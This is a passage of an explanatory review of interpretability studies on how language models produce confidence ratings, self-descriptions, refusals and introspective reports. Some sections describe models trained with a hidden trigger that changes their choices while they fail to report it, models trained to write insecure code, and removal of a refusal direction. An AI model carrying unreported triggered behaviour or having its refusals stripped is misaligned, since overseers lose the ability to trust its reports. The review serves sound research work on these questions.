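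In the patching experiment, replacing the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions lowered the confidence ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original layer 25 activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next token recovered none. Restoring the activation at the final colon recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but this result is less informative because the rating comes directly from that activation.

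Mean ablation replaced the activation at the line break with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions, which removed information specific to the question. This partly disrupted the confidence ratings, so the activation is partly necessary for them as well as partly sufficient.

These results alone could mean that the line break stores the answer's identity and later tokens evaluate it. The swaps described earlier make this less likely because they shifted the rating towards the donor's confidence level, whereas swapping in another answer's identity should disrupt the rating about equally whatever that level is. The shift was largest at layer 26.

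### The path from the answer to the rating

The line break's effects came from earlier layers than the final colon's, which suggests that information moves from the line break to the colon. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues stopped chosen tokens from attending to others. They used a short prompt to ask the model for a confidence digit from 0 to 9.

Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the place where the model states its confidence.

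In the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the final colon had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens between them could relay the information. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed.

The line break therefore carries much but not all of the information. Some of the rest may pass through the tokens of the rating request, which can also attend to the answer. The model could evaluate the answer at those tokens, once the rating is requested, and blocking only the final colon's attention would not reveal this. The researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway but not the only one.

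### Whether the rating reads the state that chose the answer

The network chooses the answer's first token at the colon before the answer. If it read its stated confidence directly from that choice, changing the activation at the colon should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation there all left the rating unchanged, although the same interventions at the line break changed it on the same questions.

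Token probabilities also explained little of the variance in stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average and minimum, and together these summaries explained 10% of the variance. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, the model's stated confidence in the same answer in a different run explained about 40%.

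The 10% is better evidence than the 38%. If the rating were simply read off the token probabilities, it should follow them much more closely. The 38% comes from a probe, and it peaks at layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best. The probe also took thousands of numbers as input, while the token probabilities provided six.

Together, the experiments indicate that the confidence rating depends on the finished answer and a stored evaluation of that answer, not on the state that selected it. The network computes the evaluation after the answer, so the evaluation cannot have affected the answer and is not a mechanism that the answer and the rating share.

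The two outputs may still share an earlier variable. For example, Gemma's activations at the subject's name in the question might encode how much the model has learned about that subject, and the model might use this both to answer and to rate the answer. Interventions at the colon would miss this variable. A researcher could look for it by patching activations at the name and measuring how both outputs change.

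A later evaluation may still use the same machinery that chose the answer. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, conclude that human confidence and error monitoring both rely on processing that continues after a decision, within the systems that made it. Gemma might similarly use the same components to recall the fact again at the line break, then compare the result with the printed answer. The experiments show that Gemma does not read the rating from the original choice, but they don't show that the evaluation uses different parts of the network.

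The main findings also held for numerical ratings, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swaps at the line break worked but ablation had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the written reasoning, especially near its end, so this information could probably reach the final colon from there.

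### Detecting and correcting errors

If the stored evaluation can disagree with the answer, it should help the model notice mistakes. Small models often fail to validate sums they can compute, but Gemma 3 27B had some success checking its answers to trivia questions. When Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. When they asked for a second answer, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

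Among wrong answers, the model's earlier stated confidence predicted which ones it would accept (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did no better than chance (0.48). AUROC here is the probability that a measure ranks a random accepted answer above a random rejected one, so chance is 0.5. This result is hard to explain if the model was judging its answers by their token probabilities.

The model could also judge answers it had not chosen. The researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers and presented them as another candidate's. They measured performance with d′, which is 0 when a model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The model's d′ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers in the main experiment. Judging an answer therefore does not require the state that chose it. The model's own errors were the hardest for it to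 detect, perhaps because the same mistaken knowledge led it to give an answer and then accept it, or because its own errors were more plausible.

In a smaller test set, corrupting the answer's tokens reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's activation at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss, but ablating the line break alone did almost nothing. The last token of the answer was necessary, and in some middle layers ablating both positions did more damage than ablating that token alone. The two positions seem to hold partly redundant copies of the information. These experiments did not include swaps, so the restored activation might have carried the answer's identity and allowed the model to evaluate the answer afresh at later tokens.

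The line break also held some information about which errors the model could fix. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe at the line break predicted which replacements would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and the other measures of the model's behaviour were near chance. This effect was modest, but it was larger in Qwen and when Gemma judged the GPT-4o answers.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

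*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the lack of any effect at the colon before the answer. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. Steering at the last token before the answer moved the abstention rate from 66.5% when steered most strongly toward low confidence to 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. Without the fifth option, activations at that position explained 39% of the variance in the confidence the model later stated.

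The results are compatible because the tasks differ. In a multiple-choice question, the model can evaluate every option before it answers. Abstaining was also one of the options, so steering at that position acted directly on the choice. The experiment did not test whether the same steering changed stated confidence.

The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options. But they measured confidence by the options' output probabilities, which also determine whether the model abstains. The finding therefore nearly restates the effect and provides little evidence about an internal evaluation.

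Later work connects stated confidence to a decision made after the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 AUROC on average. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

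A rating that measured only correctness could produce a gap like this if the model abstained whenever its rating fell below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could predict. In models that did not reason in writing, the rest of the rating still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

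In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, predicted its later decision about abstaining with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed that decision. The confidence rating and the decision may therefore share a mechanism, even though the rating and the original answer do not appear to. This would be less surprising, since the rating and the decision are both judgements of the same printed answer.

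### Evidence for a less discerning source

In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues give a less favourable account of stated confidence. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had got wrong and replaced each wrong answer with the right one. Using only the cases where this lowered the model's stated confidence, they looked for the circuit behind the change.

Removing the circuit's 3,000 most important connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence ratings over low ones. This circuit was mostly in the middle and later layers, while the circuit for recalling facts also included earlier ones. Tests suggested that the confidence circuit responded to whichever answer was in the prompt, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit's components may push ratings up by default.

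This agrees with the work on Gemma that stated confidence does not come directly from the process that produced the answer, but it casts doubt on how good the later evaluation is. Both accounts could be right if late components add a constant push towards high ratings to an evaluation that varies between questions. Swaps compare questions, so they would not detect a push that is the same for all questions. The models also differ greatly in size. In addition, a circuit found only in cases where the truth lowered confidence may not represent how the models usually rate their answers.

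Other evidence suggests a shared source. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Teplica and colleagues, who found that a model's uncertainty arises largely in the same parts of the network that support factual accuracy. But that study measured uncertainty with probes rather than by asking the model to state it.

The relation between an answer's probability and the model's stated confidence also varies between models. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked both over the course of a conversation about a trivia question. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became more likely while stated confidence did not rise in 172 of 200 cases, and in 51 of those it fell. In Phi-4, stated confidence moved the other way.

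## Steering behaviour and self-description with the same direction

A model can describe itself in general terms, for example as cautious or fond of gambling, as well as rate its confidence in a single answer. To test whether one internal variable drives both the general description and the model's choices, researchers can steer the model with the same direction in two separate runs, one in which it makes choices and one in which it describes itself.

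### How the test works

A typical edit is:

h → h + ασv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of ordinary activations along v. The dose, α, is the same in both runs. The researcher also subtracts the direction, and measures its effect as the difference between the outputs with +α and −α.

If the direction changes only one output, the two outputs do not share that variable, although they may share another. If it changes both, the direction may still mix two separate variables, like the tilted direction in the toy network, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher found the direction.

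### Risk-taking in four models

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues ran this test on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026).

Two gambling tasks from psychology measured the model's behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is given the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards, what each other card earns and what a loss card costs, and it gives the number of cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it gives the number of times it would pump a balloon. Each pump earns money but may burst the balloon, which wipes out the earnings.

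The researchers measured self-report with two questionnaires designed for people. The Big Five Inventory covers general personality and does not mention risk. In DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races. The researchers scored all four tests from the probabilities of the possible answers. For example, the score on the card task was the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards.

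They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- **Task instructions** contrast prompts such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" with prompts that call for caution.
- **Own choices** use no descriptions of risk. The researchers ranked card boards by how many cards the model expected to turn over, then compared its activations on the high and low boards. They did the same for the balloon task.
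- **Risk descriptions** contrast people who seek thrills or gamble with people who avoid risk.
- **Personality profiles** contrast traits that go with risk-taking in people, such as being outgoing and impulsive, with their opposites.

The table gives median effects as multiples of the standard deviation of the effects of random directions. An effect had to exceed about 3.5 of these standard deviations to count. A case is one method applied to one model on one task.

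| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Behavioural cases that passed | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 |

Directions from the two kinds of trait description passed in 31 of 40 self-report cases but in none of the 40 behavioural cases. Directions from the model's own choices showed the opposite pattern. Only task instructions changed both self-reports and behaviour.

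Weak steering does not explain the failure of the trait descriptions. When Kocielnik and colleagues raised the dose to eight times its usual value, the average effect on behaviour stayed within the range of random directions. A few individual cases passed at higher doses, but in some of them Qwen became more cautious when the direction should have made it bolder. Putting the same descriptions in the prompt typically affected the outputs about 11 times as much as steering did, but behaviour still accounted for only about 15% of the combined change in behaviour and self-report.

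The result for the model's own choices is harder to interpret. These directions kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them from one gambling task to the other, so they do not seem to encode a general willingness to take risks. A board with few loss cards is a good reason to turn over more cards, whatever the player's attitude to risk. The directions may therefore partly encode how favourable the board looks, and there would be no reason for that to change the model's answers to a personality questionnaire.

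The balloon results also need some caution. The models rarely output a bare number on that task, so the scores are based on only about 4% of the probability.

### How much of the effect comes from surface cues

The task instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" tells the model to choose a large number as well as to take risks. Task instructions had looked like the best evidence for a shared variable, so Kocielnik and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by building twelve more directions from surface features of the tasks and questionnaires. One, which contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with "Always turn over few cards", moved the card task by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the direct instruction to take risks.

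Removing the twelve surface directions from the steering vectors reduced the effect of the task-instruction vectors on behaviour to 32% of its original size (interval 18% to 47%). The remainder did not pass the threshold at any dose. The same vectors kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report, and directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour.

Taking more risk in the card task means turning over more cards, so a control that removes the idea of a large quantity may remove part of the risk-taking as well as a shortcut. The result still shows that task instructions are poor evidence of a general disposition behind both outputs.

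### Removing a direction from the vector or from the network

A researcher can remove a direction q of length 1 in two places. One option is to remove it from the steering vector before adding that vector to the network:

v → v − (v · q)q

The other is to remove it from the network's activations at every layer and token position while the model runs:

h → h − (h · q)q

The first edit shows whether the steering vector's effect depends on its component along q. The second shows whether the effect passes through q anywhere in the network, including in layers after the one where the researcher adds the vector.

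Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers. A later layer adds the first to the second, and the output copies the second. Adding v = (1, 0) then raises the output by 1. If q is (0, 1), removing q from v changes nothing, because v has no component along q. But removing q from every activation sets the second number to zero, so the steering has no effect.

In the risk study, removing the own-choice directions from the task-instruction vectors left 102% of those vectors' effect on self-report, while removing them from every activation left only 29%. The own-choice directions barely changed self-report on their own, but the network apparently relied on the part of its activation space they occupy to turn the task instructions into changed ratings.

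The two outputs may still not share a variable for risk. Both the tasks and the questionnaires require numerical answers, so removing a direction from the whole network may simply damage its ability to choose a number. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve surface directions from every activation, steering had almost no effect on self-report, whereas removing twelve random directions made little difference. But removing the surface directions also changed the models' ratings when there was no steering, which is a sign of such damage.

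### Setting the report against the behaviour

The researchers also mixed a direction B, from the model's own choices, with a direction S, from trait descriptions:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS, rescaled to length 1

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The mixture pushes behaviour and self-report the same way when s = 1 and opposite ways when s = −1. If B and S were the same direction, the mixture with s = −1 would be (1 − 2β)B before rescaling. Behaviour and self-report would then always move together, and would reverse once β passed 0.5.

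Opposed mixtures moved the two outputs in opposite ways in 89% of cases in Qwen, 83% in Llama, 70% in Ministral and 69% in OLMo. A steered model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk, or the reverse. Matching mixtures moved the outputs the same way in 91% of cases. These figures leave out combinations in which S failed to raise the questionnaire score. Including them lowers the overall rate for opposed mixtures from 77% to about 71%.

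Much of this follows from the earlier results, because if B mainly changes behaviour and S mainly changes self-report, adding them should change both. The mixtures add evidence that no link in these models is strong enough to prevent the two outputs from moving in opposite directions. The outputs did seem weakly linked, since opposed mixtures worked less often when B alone also changed self-report. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 made opposition more common but reduced the effect on the card task from 42.4 to 8.8 units.

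### One vector for a habit and its description

Experiments on learned habits suggest the opposite. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on varied two-option scenarios, always rewarding the riskier option or always the safer one. They did not label the options as risky or safe in the data, but the trained model could say which kind it preferred.

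The researchers trained only a small LoRA addition to one layer. It added nearly the same direction at every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then kept the original network fixed and trained a single steering vector on the choices. The steered model described its preference at least as accurately as the fine-tuned one.

Gemma's vector was trained only on choices but also changed the description. This is better evidence of sharing than finding a direction that happens to change both outputs. In the toy network with separate causes, h2 does not affect the action, so training a vector to change the action would not add any h2 to it. A vector that started at zero would then not change the report. Since Gemma's vector did change the description, some of what affected the choices probably affected the description too.

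Wang and colleagues suggest that the original network already has a general concept of risk, which it uses for many tasks, and that training finds a direction for that concept. When they compared the direction for safe choices with the network's output vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

The vector may also change the description by directly making words such as "cautious" more likely, without the model using any information about how it chooses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which mainly concerns reports of concepts that researchers inject, takes the result as a sign that awareness of habits is partly introspective. But a shared cause is enough to explain the result, and it need not involve introspection.

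In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the work to models that learned to write insecure code or to get a user to say a secret word. They used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible LoRA, in a single layer. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the learned habit.

| What the researchers trained | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
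|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that one vector recovers nearly all of the effect of fine-tuning on behaviour, but their scores measure only the model's self-descriptions, not how often the steered model wrote insecure code. They trained the vector on examples of the behaviour, so it presumably changed the behaviour to some extent.

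A single vector can also produce behaviour that the model does not report. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. The steered model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples. But when asked about the trigger, it answered less accurately than the original model, and fine-tuning with LoRA failed in the same way.

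### What could reconcile the results

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might strengthen a link between behaviour and self-report that is weak in the original model. This cannot fully explain Wang and colleagues' result, because their steering vector left the network's parameters unchanged. The pathways through which the vector affected Gemma's choices and self-description must already have existed in the model.

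The variety of the training choices may matter more. Wang and colleagues' scenarios had little in common except that one option was riskier, so a vector that worked on all of them had to capture something general. Each own-choice direction came from a single gambling task and could depend on details of that task, as the 7% transfer suggests.

The questions also differed. Bozoukov and colleagues' study typically asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which almost summarizes the habit. DOSPERT asks about recreation, health and ethics as well as money, and learning to prefer risky lotteries need not lead a model to say it would go skydiving. Similarly, people's results on different gambling tasks correlate only weakly with each other and with their answers to questionnaires about risk.

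On this account, a learned habit and the model's direct description of it can depend on the same variable, while a broad trait such as "risk-taking" may not correspond to any single variable. Bozoukov and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and steering with vectors for one habit rarely led the model to report the other. The two habits therefore don't seem to share a general direction for self-awareness.

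A direct test would train one vector on varied risky choices, then measure its effect on both gambling tasks and both questionnaires. If it changed the gambling and answers to direct questions about risk but not the personality scores, the difference between habits and traits would be a good explanation. If it did not change the gambling either, the sharing that Wang and colleagues found would be narrower than their general-concept hypothesis suggests.

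### Judging harm and refusing

A model's judgement that a request is harmful and its refusal to help are another pair of outputs that usually agree. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the information behind each was clearest at a different token in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing tokens, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused therefore clustered with harmless requests at the earlier token and with refused requests at the later one.

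Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from one place and a refusal direction from the other. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, yet adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests. To find out whether they did so in the same way, the researchers asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

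The harm direction changed both the judgement and the refusal, while the refusal direction changed the refusal without making the model judge the request harmful. We would expect this if the judgement of harm is one cause of refusal and the refusal direction acts after that judgement.

The test has a weakness, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers said that the refusal direction works shallowly, by making the model produce refusal words. Steering with it could therefore push the answer towards "No" and hide a change in the judgement. The effect of the harm direction may also vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that, in a test with a matched random control, a harm direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B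 but none in Llama-3.1-8B.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared refusal with moral judgement, such as approving or disapproving of an action. At the token just before the reply, the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. This seems to suggest that refusal does not depend on moral knowledge in either model.

Patching gave different results. Reblitz-Richardson took matched pairs of requests that led to opposite moral judgements and copied activations from one to the other, but only along directions that encode moral content. The table shows the share of the full patch's effect that these directions reproduced in OLMo.

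| Number of moral directions in the patch | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on harm but on little of the other moral content that affects its judgements. With only 42 pairs, the size of the gap between refusal and judgement is uncertain, and the interval for one estimate included zero.

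In Llama, patching the moral directions at a middle layer reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Patching a harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals depend on much broader moral content than OLMo's, even though Llama's two decision directions are slightly closer to perpendicular than OLMo's.

### Why perpendicular directions can still be dependent

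Two directions at one layer can be perpendicular even if later layers carry information from one to the other, as in the example with two numbers. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that, in practice, changing the activation along one direction can alter the activation along a perpendicular one in later layers.

Perpendicular directions can also lead to the same output. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five steering vectors for supposedly different traits. The vectors were perpendicular, so someone who looked only at the angles would have counted five mechanisms, but all of them mainly changed how independently the model acted.

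A small overlap can still have a large shared effect. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues from a task-instruction vector, the vector lost only 5% of its length but 59% of its effect on behaviour.

Perpendicular directions can carry related information even without any intervention. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this using points spread evenly over a sphere. A point's height and its east–west position are measured along perpendicular axes and are uncorrelated. But a point at the top of the sphere has an east–west position of zero, so knowing one coordinate narrows the possible values of the other.

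Arbitrary directions in a large network are nearly perpendicular, so a low cosine between two directions is weak evidence of independence. To show that neither output depends on the other's variables, a researcher has to change each output's variables and find no effect on the other output, using a test that could have detected one.

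## Whether reports about internal states read those states

A model can also report on a passing state, such as what it is thinking about. These reports are hard to check because researchers rarely know what state the network was in. In concept injection, a researcher creates a known state by adding the activation pattern for a concept such as "bread" to the network. The researcher then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

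### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested nine Claude models this way. To find the pattern for a word, Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the test itself, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into the network, then added the pattern to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.

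A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought, which it could have inferred from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

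Lindsey's four criteria for introspection are accuracy, grounding, internality (which rules out inferences from the model's own output) and metacognitive representation. The last requires the network, before or while it writes the report, to represent internally that it is in the state it reports.

To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about", as it would anyway, and then complete the sentence with "love". The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the network would not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love.

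Asking the model whether there is an injected thought makes this shortcut harder, because making the model more likely to say "bread" does not in itself make it more likely to say "yes". Lindsey treats correct answers to this question as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but did not look for the representation itself.

### Other explanations for a "yes"

Injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This result may not hold for every model. Godet found that steering Mistral-22B raised "yes" answers about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injection. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance in a task with no yes-or-no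 answer.

A model might also claim to detect a thought because the claim lets it talk about the concept. When Lindsey invited Claude to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

Success depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. Even successful replies often included claims that nobody could check, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense".

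In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, Claude said it had meant to say the word.

Claude's judgement therefore depended on activations from before the word, as well as on the text. In an ordinary reply, those activations might cause both the word and Claude's later claim that it intended the word, which would be a shared mechanism. But the injection may also have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, so that Claude judged the word by its relevance without recalling an intention. This experiment worked best at an earlier layer than the detection experiment, which suggests the two abilities use different mechanisms.

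### Why naming is easier than detecting

If a researcher adds the direction for "bread" late in the network, the model can unsurprisingly output "bread". Detecting the injection takes a further step, because the pattern for "bread" doesn't indicate that it was injected. Morris and Plunkett therefore consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the internal state being reported.

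*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts to study separately how well Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept and how well it names it. To measure naming alone, the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish. Naming worked best when they injected the concept in late layers, while detection worked best with injection in the middle layers.

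Some concepts were much easier to detect than others. Their patterns might have pointed more along one direction that favours "yes". To test this, the researchers took the average difference between easily detected and rarely detected concepts and swapped activations along it. This lowered the detection rate for the easy concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything except that direction lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%.

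The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their patterns, then the negative of that difference. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

They then traced a circuit in the feedforward parts of the network. Features they call gates are active by default and push the model to answer "No". Most gates are in layers 45 to 61. Earlier features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to injected patterns and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates.

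| Gate features | Concept injected? | Model reports an injected thought |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Yes | 39.5% |
| Set to their values without an injection | Yes | 10.1% |
| Set to their values with an injection | No | Up to 25.1% |

The researchers chose the gates because these features favour "No", so some effect on the answer was likely. But intervening on the features that most favoured "Yes" had no meaningful effect, so favouring an answer does not guarantee that a feature affects it. The evidence carriers are less well understood. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

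Setting the gates to the values they take without an injection reduced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. A sentence such as "I detect an injected thought about bread" therefore contains two claims, one about whether there was an injection and one about its concept. They come from largely separate mechanisms, so one can be right when the other is wrong. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* discusses work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept.

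Lederman and Mahowald also suggest that a steered model may assign low probability to the ordinary words of the prompt and report an injection for that reason. Their evidence indicates that this explains some, but not all, of the detections.

### What training adds and hides

The ability to detect injected thoughts appears to come from the later stages of training. The version of Gemma trained only to predict text produced reports of a detected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, and no more often in trials with one. Among OLMo models saved at successive stages of training, the first whose reports distinguished the two kinds of trial was the model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

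Training can also suppress detection. When the researchers removed the direction behind refusals from Gemma's activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. Adding a single vector trained on 400 concepts raised detection of 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

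Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on stored activations. The model rarely reported the injection, although its middle layers showed signs of detecting it. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection could work raised its reported detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the network has not registered an injected concept.

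All of these experiments put the network in an artificial state. An injected concept, like a patch that produces abnormal activations, may trigger a process that ordinary activations do not. A circuit that detects abnormal activity could be useless for reporting what the network is doing during normal operation.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from patterns that occur in ordinary processing. The Anthropic researchers looked for patterns that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They call their tool the Jacobian lens:

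J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream in the final layer at the same or a later position. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of the first vector on each number of the second. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate:

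lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities. The output ranks the words that the activation would tend to make the model say.

The averaging is important because the same pattern has different effects in different prompts. In a question about a spider's legs, for example, the pattern for "spider" mainly makes the model say "8". Averaging over many prompts removes most of these particular effects and leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

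Each word in the vocabulary gets its own vector at each layer. J-space consists of the activations that can be formed by adding together a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation accounts for less than 10% of its variance.

The lens can also edit activations. To replace "soccer" with "rugby", the researchers measure how much of each word's vector the activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby" would then have 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby".

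### The same patterns in reports and silent reasoning

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It normally said "Soccer", but after this edit it said "Rugby". Some effect was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected the vectors for their influence on words. The test also can't show that Claude had thought of soccer before answering, since it may choose a sport only as it names one.

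A better test used concept patterns that the researchers had found with Lindsey's method rather than the lens. They split each pattern into its J-space part and the rest, then swapped each part separately. They did the same with patterns for the unspoken step in two-step questions, such as the spider in the question about legs. The table shows how often a swap moved the new item into the model's five most likely outputs, and how often it made the new answer to a two-step question the most likely one.

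| What the researchers swapped | New item named | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from the Jacobian lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the pattern | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the pattern | 5% | 28% |
| Rest of the pattern, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance in the naming test and 10% to 15% in the reasoning test, but produced most of the effect in both. The last row suggests that the rest of the pattern had its small effect mostly because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-space.

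The pattern for "spider" might have contained some of the pattern for "8", in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the unspoken step with swaps of the answer. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model appears to have used the step before computing the answer.

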